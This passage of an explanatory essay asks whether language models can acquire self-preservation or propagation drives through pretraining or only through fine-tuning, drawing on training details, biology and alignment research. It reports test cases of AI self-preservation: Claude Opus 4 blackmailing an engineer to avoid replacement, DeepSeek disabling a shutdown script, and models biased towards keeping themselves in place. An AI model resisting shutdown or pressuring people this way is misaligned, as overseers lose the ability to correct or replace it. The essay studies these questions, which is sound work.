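# Whether self-preservation and propagation can be trained into AI systems or only added by fine-tuning

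## The question, and how a language model is trained

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In tests, some of these assistants object to being shut down, and a few have acted to prevent it. Researchers disagree about where this behaviour comes from, and about whether anyone could give such a system a lasting tendency, like that of living things, to keep itself going or to spread copies of itself. One view is that any such tendency would remain a superficial addition to a system built to predict text.

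Claude Opus 4, which the AI company Anthropic released in May 2025, is a well-known case. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that, in fictional test scenarios, the model argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, such as "emailing pleas to key decisionmakers" (Anthropic's safety report, quoted in the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*). When the testers left it only two options, accepting replacement or blackmailing an engineer over an affair, it often chose blackmail. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral when Anthropic interviewed it about its retirement, though an interview puts much less pressure on a model than a staged emergency.

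Suppose a model writes that it does not want to be shut down. It may be echoing the text it learned from. Anthropic researchers quoted by The Next Web (2026) blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Later training may also have produced the statement. TRT World reported that Palisade Research, which tests whether models resist shutdown, has suggested that the final, safety-focused stages of training could be responsible. Fine-tuning can produce the behaviour, and *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) used it to do so on purpose. Or the model may have reached the statement by reasoning about its task. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by CleanTechnica (2025), expects a "survival drive" by default, because surviving is useful for many different goals.

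In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic later considered three explanations for the blackmail: training in good conduct had accidentally encouraged it, it had spilled over from training in other skills, or safety training had left a gap, so that the model fell back on patterns from the text it was first trained on. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chat, without the software tools that the model had in the test. In a related test about sabotage, the model also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Their explanation involves both the original text and a gap in later training, so it does not attribute the behaviour to a single stage.

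### Tokens, weights and the loss

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word splits into several. The model is a very large set of numbers called weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data, code and intermediate versions are public. The smaller Olmo 3 has about seven billion weights in 32 layers. A program passes a sequence of tokens through these layers, multiplying and adding, and produces a probability for every token that could come next.

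Training starts from weights that are close to random and improves them against a score, the next-token loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ is the full set of weights, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ of a text $T$ tokens long, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave that token after seeing the ones before it. In the text "the operator switched the machine off", the last position adds 1.61 to the sum if the model gave "off" a probability of 0.2, but only 0.22 if it gave a probability of 0.8. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens that appear in the text.

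Gradient descent is the method for lowering it. For each weight $\theta_i$, calculus gives a slope, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The training program then moves every weight a small step against its slope:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Developers use refined versions of this rule. Each update in the first stage of Olmo 3's training used about 4.2 million tokens, and the stage took roughly 1.4 million updates.

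Every update can change every weight, and nobody reserves one group of weights for grammar and another for opinions about robots. Researchers have to find out by experiment how widely a given habit is spread among the weights. The formula has no term for whether the model continues to exist. If the training text includes a story in which a robot begs not to be switched off, the updates make begging more probable after that kind of opening. The model gets better at writing the plea, but the formula does not determine whether it acquires anything like the robot's motive. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar point about arithmetic: training on prediction can produce a system that answers a sum by doing the sum, without considering how often one token follows another.

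### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. Olmo 3's smaller model was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other text. The web pages came from crawls between 2013 and 2024, when people wrote a great deal about AI.

Midtraining keeps the same loss but changes the data. Ettinger and colleagues midtrained Olmo 3 on 100 billion tokens of selected text, with extra mathematics, code and question-answering, then used a further 50 billion tokens to teach it to handle long documents. The result is the base model, which continues text fluently but is not yet a dependable assistant. Midtraining partly overlaps with the next stage, because the team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data to prepare the model for it.

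Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect example requests with good answers and train the model to predict the answers, again with the next-token loss. Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning, was trained on 45.4 billion tokens of this kind, and the version that answers directly was trained on 3.4 billion. Most of the 2.27 million examples for Think concern mathematics, code and following instructions precisely. About 90,000 concern safety and 290 concern the model's own identity, but the listed categories do not include shutdown.

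Many developers then add preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers to the same request. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point. For Olmo 3 Think, the better answers came from a large model and the worse ones from a much weaker model.

Reinforcement learning supplies no answer to copy. In Olmo 3's case the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a checking program or a second model scored them. Each answer then received an advantage, its score minus the average of the eight:

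$$A_i = r_i - \tfrac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} r_j$$

Updates made the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable. Answers scored higher for correct mathematics, code that passed its tests, following stated constraints and good conversation. The model still produces one token at a time, but it is no longer trained to predict existing text. An argument that starts from "the system only ever learned to predict the next token" therefore fits a base model better than it fits an assistant.

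| Stage (Olmo 3 7B Think) | Amount of data | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Long documents | 50 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.4 billion tokens | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Preference tuning | 150,000 pairs of answers | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

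Supervised fine-tuning thus used less than one per cent as many tokens as the stages before it. Other open models, including the one in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), follow much the same order of stages, but the proportions vary. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, another open model, was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining, 3.2 trillion in midtraining and 37.5 billion in post-training. The experimental models in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) were trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining, 50 billion in midtraining and about 4 billion in supervised fine-tuning.

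The later stages look even smaller when compared by learning rate instead of token count, because the rate for preference tuning was almost 4,000 times lower than the peak in pretraining. They look bigger when compared by calendar time. For the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for the base model and 9 for post-training, although the 9 days include repeated trial runs. They later continued its reinforcement learning for another 21 days and stopped because they ran short of computing power, although the scores were still rising. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish comparable figures for their leading models, and reinforcement learning may take up a much larger share of their training.

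### Drives and goals

A drive here means a standing disposition to bring about some result, active across many situations and not tied to one instruction. The psychologist Peter J. Marshall uses the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when the battery runs low, in an essay summarised by Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*. The designers built in this behaviour, and it keeps the machine running, but it falls well short of a drive because it is a single response to a single signal.

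Self-preservation means acting so that one continues to exist, keeps running or stays unchanged. Propagation means acting so that copies of oneself or one's traits spread. A model that copied its weights to another computer would be doing both. A model that accepted retirement but trained its successor to share its values would be propagating without preserving itself.

A system can behave as if it had a drive without having one. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a small model chose between the words KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios, and the researchers state that choosing KEEP does not demonstrate a motive or intention. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) goes further and treats self-preservation language as an echo of human writing about survival. In its tests, longer prompts increased such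 language in 10 of 12 models, and prompts with added constraints suppressed it in most. Behaviour that varies with the wording of the prompt looks less like a standing disposition, but the variation does not rule one out, since even a strong drive in an animal shows more in some circumstances than in others.

Asking a model whether it wants to survive is not much help. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, observes in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its own welfare as if it had been trained in how to answer them. Because safety training may likewise teach models to deny any interest in survival, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca (2026) studied choices instead of statements in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave 23 models the same software-upgrade decision twice, once in the role of the system facing replacement and once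 in the role of its proposed successor. An unbiased judge would decide the same way both times. Most of the models decided by role rather than merit in more than 40 per cent of cases, typically by inventing drawbacks of switching when they were the incumbent. The bias shrank when the researchers presented the successor as a continuation of the model itself. These choices are better evidence than what a model says about itself, but a model could also have picked up the habit from the many human texts in which incumbents defend their positions.

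An AI system could pursue survival as a final goal, wanted for its own sake, or as an instrumental goal, wanted as a means to something else. Adler's remark about survival as a useful step describes an instrumental goal. The two can lead to identical behaviour in a single test but different behaviour when the circumstances change. In October 2026 the Chinese safety organisation Fangcun AI gave the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a series of mathematics problems and warned it that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown script. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań* reports that the model disabled the script in 39 per cent of runs, but in only 2.56 per cent when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. That drop is easier to explain if the model was trying to finish its work than if it valued survival for its own sake,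 although a final goal that usually gives way to direct orders would produce the same numbers.

### Timing, depth and durability

People who ask whether a drive is "built in" or "added on" tend to ask three questions at once: when the system acquired the drive, how many of its parts carry it, and how hard it is to remove. A built-in drive was present in the process that formed the whole system, and is therefore presumed to be carried by many of the system's parts. An added-on drive comes from later training of a system already formed. Many people also assume that a drive carried by many parts must be hard to remove. Either inference could be wrong, which is a reason to treat the three questions separately.

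Researchers can study when a system acquired a disposition by comparing versions of the model saved after each training stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) did this for a different kind of behaviour, using two generations of Olmo and the Swiss model Apertus, whose developers released such versions. One of the Olmo variants goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which helps to separate the effects of the later stages. Even with these comparisons, the timing can be hard to determine, because a base model may contain everything needed for a plea against shutdown but produce one only after later training has given it the role of an assistant who could be shut down.

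Depth means how many of the system's weights or layers contribute to the disposition, and how many someone would have to change to remove it. Knowing when the disposition was acquired is not enough to determine its depth, because fine-tuning can also adjust every weight, though usually by smaller amounts.

Durability is how well a behaviour survives later training that does not aim to keep it. The obvious way to test this is to train the model on something unrelated, such as mathematics, and then measure the behaviour again. For example, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about good conduct by AI systems, and the improvement in its behaviour lasted through later reinforcement learning.

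One answer need not determine the others. A model could pick up a habit from a few pages in pretraining, store it in relatively few weights and lose it after a few hours of fine-tuning. It could also acquire a drive in the last week of reinforcement learning that involves most of its layers and survives everything its developers do afterwards. Evidence that a model acquired self-preservation late in training would therefore not show how much of the model carries it or how easily it could be removed.

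## The case that a drive must be built in at every level

Some writers think that timing, depth and durability go together, and they argue from biology. Almost every part of an animal helps to keep it alive, from the enzymes that repair its DNA to the brain circuits that make it run from a predator. Training has shaped a language model just as thoroughly, but to predict text. These writers infer that a survival aim could only be an addition to such a system. The argument appears in essays, newsletters and forum posts, but no standard paper sets it out. Hardly anyone who uses part of it endorses the whole, so any complete version is a reconstruction.

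### Survival at every level of a rat

A rat's DNA breaks down constantly, even in a healthy animal. Water inside the cell breaks the bonds that hold the letters of the genetic code to their backbone. *Repair and regeneration across the lifespan* (2026) puts the loss at between 10,000 and 50,000 letters per cell per day. *DNA repair as a shared hallmark in cancer and ageing* (2022), which includes other kinds of damage, puts the figure for mammals at up to 100,000 a day. Enzymes repair most of this damage. Where a letter is missing, they typically cut out the damaged spot and fill the gap by copying from the opposite strand.

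Pumps in each cell's membrane push sodium out and bring potassium in. If they stop, water enters and the cell swells and dies. The pumps run on energy from metabolism, the chemistry that breaks down food and builds new enzymes, membrane and pumps. Signalling between nerve cells also helps maintain the cells. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), describes a finding by Chintaluri and Vogels that some neurons fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds.

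A rat's immune cells attack bacteria whose molecules differ from the rat's own. They also release substances that cause fever and make the rat sleep more, which helps it recover. When energy runs low, hormones from the stomach and fat tissue act on the brain, and the rat goes looking for food. If the rat steps on something sharp, a circuit in the spinal cord pulls the paw back before the brain has registered the injury.

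A laboratory rat that has never met a cat will still freeze or hide at the smell of one. Such reactions depend on the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain. Harshdeep Anand, in *The Missing Instinct*, cites 2024 research that found this region to be central to defence, feeding and reproduction in every group of vertebrates studied, including lampreys. That would make the arrangement roughly 450 million years old.

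Planning adds another level above these, as when a rat remembers which tunnel led to food and which to trouble. *The ecology of human fear* (2015) describes the human forebrain as strongly connected to the midbrain's systems for fight, flight and freezing, but also in competition with them. People can feel this competition when they hold their breath, because after a minute or two the urge to breathe usually overrides the decision to hold it.

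A rat can survive without much of its ability to plan, but it would not last long without DNA repair or membrane pumps. Anand cites experiments in which rats that had lost more than 95 per cent of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that supports flexible learning, still fed, groomed, found their way about and reproduced. According to Lundh's (2026) summary of *The Four Realms of Existence*, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux similarly describes human beings as four nested levels: biological, neurobiological, cognitive and conscious.

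The biology shows that parts at every level help the rat survive, but it takes a further argument to conclude that each part wants anything or has goals. An enzyme that mends DNA, for example, has no feelings or goals. LeDoux (2022) argues in *As soon as there was life, there was danger* that detecting and responding to danger may be as old as life itself, but that felt fear is a product of the cortex.

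### From self-maintenance to goals

The philosopher Hans Jonas made such an argument. A stone can go on existing without doing anything, but an organism must constantly replace the matter it consists of to remain the same individual. Because it can fail at this, Jonas argued, things in its surroundings are good or bad for it, and purpose began with the first living cell.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, working in Santiago in the early 1970s, reached a similar idea from cell biology. They called it autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, join the two lines of thought. By their definition, an autopoietic system is a network of processes that make and break down components, where the components

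1. continuously regenerate the network that produces them, and
2. make the system a distinct unit in the space where it exists.

A cell fits both conditions. Its enzymes build the membrane and help to build more enzymes, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart. Weber and Varela hold that such a system's one basic purpose is to maintain its own identity, and that other things acquire meaning in relation to it. Sucrose is just a molecule until a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to stay alive. The philosopher Evan Thompson, who had worked with Varela, developed the idea in *Mind in Life* (2007), arguing that the organisation of any living thing is already a simple version of the organisation of minds.

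In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), Seth contrasts cells with factories and computers. A car factory produces cars and a computer produces output, but neither produces itself. Seth writes that an organism's drive to stay alive "doesn't bottom out anywhere in particular" and reaches into the metabolism of each cell. Seth is mainly concerned with whether AI could be conscious, a separate question, but the argument about drives relies on the same claim about how deep self-maintenance goes.

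In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply this tradition to language models. To count as an agent, they argue, a system must produce or at least sustain itself as an individual, have norms that arise from doing so, and be the source of its own interactions with its environment. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. ChatGPT, in their judgement, fails the first two and partly fails the last, because people build and maintain it, its loss function comes from outside, and it runs only in response to a prompt. Their two terms for language models refer to human purposes rather than the model's own. A pretrained model is "purpose-structured" because it learned from texts full of human purposes, and fine-tuning makes it "purpose-bound" by keeping its output within limits that people find acceptable.

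Part of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence is out of date. They say that a model never notices a mistake unless someone asks, and take this as a sign that it lacks norms, but current reasoning models often correct themselves halfway through an answer. They could reply that the standard of correctness still came from training, but their argument would then depend mostly on how they define a goal. If only a self-producing system can have goals, a program that copied itself to other machines and resisted every attempt at deletion would have none, although it would plainly have a drive in the sense of a standing disposition. Some philosophers also object that Jonas started from our own experience of being alive, and that finding the same striving in a bacterium is anthropomorphism.

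The case against built-in survival drives in language models depends on the claim that a purpose served by many levels of a system is more firmly established than one introduced at the top. It does not require that only living things have goals.

### The four premises

Put together from its scattered statements, the argument runs as follows:

1. Selection for survival and reproduction shaped every level of an organism.
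2. Training for next-token prediction shaped every weight of a language model.
3. Whatever shaped every level of a system is pervasive and hard to remove, while anything added to a finished system is narrow and easy to remove.
4. Present language models could acquire survival aims only in the later stages of training.

Therefore any survival aim in a present language model is an addition, and a narrow and removable one.

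The engineer Eric Drexler comes closest to making this case in full in *The Resource Frame* (2026), published in AI Prospects. Evolution selects whole organisms, he writes, and those that fail contribute nothing further. Every living animal comes from an unbroken chain of DNA copying that goes back billions of years, so self-preservation was a precondition for everything else the animal can do. In training, by contrast, even a poor intermediate version supplies information for the next step, and no individual system has to preserve itself for the process to continue. Drexler concludes that survival-oriented behaviour in language models consists of learned patterns, which depend on context and are easier to modify than foundational drives. But he claims only that such drives do not emerge by default, and he accepts that deliberate design could produce goal-directed systems that preserve themselves.

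Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun put forward the biological premise in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They described survival goals as instincts deep in the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms, and argued that AI had no need to evolve them. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy supports the premise about prediction, writing that most of a model's training signal comes from imitating human text and that everything else "gets bolted on". Astral Codex Ten reports a blunter version from readers of another article, who regard fine-tuning as extra layers on top of a next-token predictor. Taken literally, this is usually wrong, because fine-tuning normally adjusts existing weights.

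Later stages of training also shape a model. Karpathy mentions that reinforcement learning encourages a model to guess what task lies behind a problem, and that large-scale testing on users encourages flattery. Neither directly rewards survival, which is consistent with the argument, but both weaken the premise that prediction shaped the whole system.

#### What makes a trait hard to remove

The argument depends most on the premise about removal, which has the least support. The best basis for it is generative entrenchment, an idea from the philosopher William Wimsatt that Seth takes up from Rosa Cao's work. Evolution builds new functions on old ones, so over time more parts come to depend on an old part, and changing it disturbs all of them. Cao's example is nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes and has many functions in the brain. An artificial replacement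 for neurons would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places.

A toy calculation makes the mechanism clearer. Suppose that $n$ other functions depend on a part, and that each has an independent chance $q$ of surviving a change to it. The chance that the change does no harm at all is

$$P = q^{\,n}$$

With $q = 0.99$, the chance that every dependant copes with a change is about 90 per cent for 10 dependants and less than 1 per cent for 500. A part with 500 dependants will therefore hardly ever change, even though any one of them would almost certainly cope.

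How entrenched a part is depends on how many functions rely on it, not on how much selection or training shaped it. The premise is plausible because early traits have had longer for other functions to come to rely on them. But this could also happen to a late addition. If a developer gave a model a survival aim halfway through a long period of reinforcement learning, skills learned afterwards might come to rely on it, while a quirk from pretraining that nothing else uses might vanish after a little fine-tuning. Cao and Seth also use entrenchment to explain why silicon may be unable to replace neurons, and applying it to drives in language models is a further step that needs evidence from the models themselves.

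#### Whether survival aims can only come late

The text that models learn from is a problem for the premise about timing. It is full of people who want to live, gain power and reach long-term goals, and Drexler calls the copying of such patterns the mimicry channel. If such a pattern is already a survival aim, models acquire it during pretraining, the stage that shapes every weight, and the premise is false. Defenders of the premise have to say that the pattern becomes an aim only when later training gives the model a lasting character of its own. That is reasonable, but it makes the premise depend heavily on what counts as an aim.

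Anand gives another reason to think that nothing in ordinary training produces a drive for self-preservation. Reward depends on the quality of a response, and the model does not have to persist to earn more of it. When an AI agent fails, the user suffers the consequences. The philosopher Maarten Boudry adds, in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, that a chess program will not resist being switched off even when one move from checkmate. Its goal exists only within the game, whereas an animal's interest in staying alive carries over from one situation to the next.

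AI systems still undergo some selection, however. Boudry and Simon Friederich wrote *The Selfish Machine* in reply to Dan Hendrycks, who thinks that competition between AI developers already exposes their systems to natural selection. Boudry instead compares AI systems to domestic animals, because developers choose which systems to continue and favour the obliging ones. His comparison seems more accurate at present. But breeders also decide which lines survive, and on Boudry's account a line of models is most likely to survive if it pleases people. He agrees that the comparison would not hold for AI systems that copied themselves without supervision over many generations.

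In *There is only one goal*, Jamie Freestone draws a different conclusion from the same biology. Freestone argues that anything that fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear, so a competent AI would have to put its own continuation before every other task. But things can also last without doing anything, because somebody else looks after them. A model's weights survive because a company stores them, much as a book survives because libraries keep copies.

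### Organisms that do not preserve themselves

The machinery inside a cell serves the survival of the whole body, which sometimes requires the cell to die. The biological premise is therefore false if it means that every part of an animal works to keep itself alive. In the small worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, 1,090 body cells form during development, and 131 of them then self-destruct on a fixed schedule. In a human embryo, cells between the fingers die, which helps separate the fingers. A cell with badly damaged DNA may also destroy itself, which protects the body against cancer.

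Whole animals die in this way too. A worker honeybee's barbed sting lodges in the skin of a mammal, and pulling free tears her abdomen open. She would seldom have had offspring of her own, and the colony she defends contains her mother and sisters, who share many of her genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the general condition in 1964. A gene for costly help spreads when

$$r\,b > c$$

where $c$ is the number of offspring the helper gives up, $b$ is the number of extra offspring its relatives gain, and $r$ measures how closely they are related. Between parent and young, $r$ is one half. Suppose a bird would have raised two more chicks, but dies saving three that will each raise two of their own. Then $rb$ is 3 and $c$ is 2, so a tendency to make that sacrifice can spread.

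Programmed cell death, the bee's sting and parental sacrifice all fit the premise once it refers to the spread of genes, with survival built in only as far as it helps them spread. Jonas had already rejected survival as the measure of life, remarking in a passage that Weber and Varela quote that if permanence were the point, life should never have started. But the corrected premise leaves the argument open to the objection that what shapes a system need not be what it wants, since animals want food, safety and mates, and hardly any want to spread their genes.

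Suicide is a harder case, because relatives usually gain nothing from it and often suffer greatly. Anand discusses martyrs and soldiers who throw themselves on grenades, and considers the reply that they are preserving something larger, such as a family or a cause. But Anand also recognizes that if every counterexample is explained as a form of survival, no observation could count against the theory. Anand settles on a narrower claim, that only a being with a stake in its own life can choose to give it up.

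Suicide is compatible with the premise about what shaped organisms, since selection produces imperfect results. Freestone gives the example of parasites so virulent that they destroy their hosts and themselves. Suicide is a bigger problem for the premise about removal. Selection has worked on survival for billions of years and at every level of the body, yet a state of mind that developed within a single lifetime can override the drive to survive, even while the person's cells go on repairing their DNA. A drive can therefore be almost impossible to remove and still stop controlling behaviour. Conversely, a late and shallow addition to an AI system might determine what the system does at a critical moment.

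### Predictions that an experiment could check

If the argument is right, removing a survival aim introduced by fine-tuning should cause almost no loss in a model's other abilities. Researchers could test this by giving a model such an aim, removing it, and measuring the change in its mathematics, coding and general command of language. Removing an aim on which much else depended would impair many of those abilities, just as damage to a rat's metabolism affects everything the rat does.

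Aims added by fine-tuning should also fade quickly. Further fine-tuning on something benign, such as mathematics, should weaken a fine-tuned reluctance to be shut down more than it weakens habits the model acquired in pretraining. A fair comparison requires introducing the same material in equal amounts at each stage. Otherwise the pretrained habit may last longer only because the model saw a thousand times more text about it.

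The third prediction is that self-preservation added by fine-tuning will be narrow. A model trained to argue against its replacement in office emails should also do so in similar emails, but largely stop when it is writing software, speaking another language or playing a differently named assistant. If the aim carried over to all of these, it would start to look like a drive, even if it was added late in training.

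Researchers could test this argument by fine-tuning a model to have both a survival aim and a pointless habit, such as ending answers with a rhyme. If the argument is right, the two should be equally fragile because both were added late. If the survival aim consistently outlasted the habit, timing could not be the whole explanation. The aim might draw on patterns already in the base model, or persist because it is useful for other tasks.

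A variation on the same experiment could test entrenchment. One group of models would receive the survival aim at the very end of training, and another would receive it earlier and then learn new skills in settings where staying in operation helped them succeed. If the aim persisted much more strongly in the second group, then its durability would depend on how heavily later learning relied on it, and a drive would not need to be present from the beginning to last.

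Anand proposes a test of the wider theory that survival comes first and intelligence grows out of it. A system's continued existence would depend on its performance, so that failure would harm the system as well as its operator. Anand writes that it would be surprising if the system still showed no tendency towards self-preservation, and that this result would be a reason to give up the view.

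## The reply that what shapes a system is not what it wants

According to the argument from biology, prediction is to a language model what survival is to an organism, the purpose that every part serves. A drive for self-preservation would then arrive late in a system already devoted to prediction. Critics reply that this confuses what a system was selected for with what, if anything, the resulting system aims at. People use contraception even though evolution selected for reproduction, and a model trained to predict likewise need not care about predicting.

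### Scott Alexander's levels

The blogger Scott Alexander makes this reply in a February 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay on next-token prediction. The essay responds to a dispute over Kelsey Piper's article in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. Piper had pointed out how much later training changes a model. A base model given the words "answer in iambic pentameter" treats them as part of a text to continue, whereas a model trained on instructions tries to write the verse. Some readers dismissed this as extra layers on a predictor, and Alexander replies that people are predictors too, at the same level of description.

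| Level | Human being | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Process that designed the learner | Evolution, favouring survival and reproduction | AI companies, seeking profit |
| Learning | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| Result of learning | A model of the world, ordinary thoughts | Probably also a model of the world |
| Underlying mechanism | Patterns of activity in neurons | Patterns of activity produced by the weights |

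The genome has no room for a native vocabulary or a mother's face, so evolution produced a brain that can learn them. According to predictive coding, an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver next and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. A child may learn addition partly because it helps the brain predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But a child doing a sum is thinking about the numbers, not about the teacher's next word, let alone about having descendants.

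Alexander also gives the example of a monk who takes a vow of celibacy. The monk decides this with a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction, but his circumstances are very unlike those in which that brain evolved.

The essay's main example from AI is about line breaks. In a text with lines of fixed width, the line break is itself a token, so a model that predicts one is doing next-token prediction in the most literal sense. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. The model cannot see the page. It has to infer the width from earlier lines, keep count of the characters so far, and check whether the next word will fit. If the count is $c$, the next word has $w$ letters and the line holds $k$ characters, a break is due when

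$$c + 1 + w > k$$

In one of their examples, the limit is 50 characters and the line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. A space and the word "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model starts a new line. When the element is tin, the total is 46 and the word fits.

Early layers of the model add up the lengths of the tokens. The model represents the running count as a position along a twisting curve in a six-dimensional space of internal activity. Attention heads, the components that combine information from different places in the text, rotate this curve against a similar one for the line width to find how many characters are left. Ten internal features each respond to a different range of counts, much as place cells in a mouse's brain respond to different locations. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model relied on this mechanism by interfering with it.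 Deleting the activity that carried the count seriously harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break, and substituting a false count changed where the model broke the line.

The line-break study is good evidence that prediction training can build something much more elaborate than a table of which token tends to follow which. It is weak evidence about aims, because a system that aimed only at prediction would also need to count characters. The monk has an aim that conflicts with the criterion that shaped the monk's brain, and the study shows no comparable conflict.

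### Taste buds, mazes and rewards

Alexander took the monk's lesson from an older idea in evolutionary psychology. In 1992 John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximising fitness. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes their reason, which is that natural selection cannot adjust an individual's behaviour to suit a particular situation. Selection only changes which inherited mechanisms become common.

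Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this to taste in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). Sugar and fat were scarce fifty thousand years ago, and people who liked them reproduced more. Both are now cheap, but people still like them. If taste tracked fitness, someone with too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious. Yudkowsky distinguishes three things about a taste bud: its cause, a long history of ancestors who ate well; its shape, a sensor connected to circuits for learning; and its consequences today. Only the shape is in the body, just as a screwdriver contains no record of what its designer wanted and will not change shape to fit a different screw.

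Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, brought the distinction into machine learning and made it more exact. They call a system an "optimizer" only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in but is not an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. Training searches through possible weights for those that score well on the base objective. If the trained model also searches, it has its own objective, which they call the mesa-objective.

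Their example is an agent that learns to find the door in a maze. During training every door happens to be red. Two objectives then fit equally well:

$$O_{\text{base}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent reaches a door}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad O_{\text{alt}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if it reaches something red}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Seeking doors and seeking red objects earn the same score in every training maze, so the score cannot favour one goal over the other. The agent's behaviour reveals which goal it learned only in a maze with a blue door and a red object that is not a door. An agent that heads for the red object can still navigate well, but it is pursuing a goal its designers never chose.

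Hubinger and colleagues use human beings as their biological example, but warn in a footnote that the comparison with evolution would not hold up under close scrutiny. They call it an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, which is about right. Human beings are a counterexample to the claim that a selected system always wants what it was selected for, but one case is very little evidence of how often such a system wants something else.

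Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning is no exception, although people commonly describe it as teaching a system to seek reward. Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot was having them. Turner counts a system as a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Selecting for reward does not guarantee such a system, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Turner adds that a similar point applies to the loss used in other kinds of training.

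*When is reward ever the optimization target* cites an objection to the essay from the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to one family of methods, which includes the kind used on Olmo 3. He had already conceded in the original text that he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. This gap is significant because a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, whereas a robot that starts from random weights has no concept of reward for training to strengthen.

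*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) therefore leaves open what a trained model wants. A model might do well in training because it wants reward, because it wants something in the distant future and needs developers to keep using it, or because it has a patchwork of narrow habits that happen to score well. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that such models could act almost identically in training and very differently afterwards. On this account, the training criterion limits which aims a system could have acquired but does not determine which it has. One possible aim is to meet the criterion itself.

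### Genes and tokens

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) reach a related conclusion from the philosophy of biology. They compare the phrase "just a next-token predictor" with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams proposed in 1966 and Richard Dawkins popularized. On that view, genes are the only things selection really acts on.

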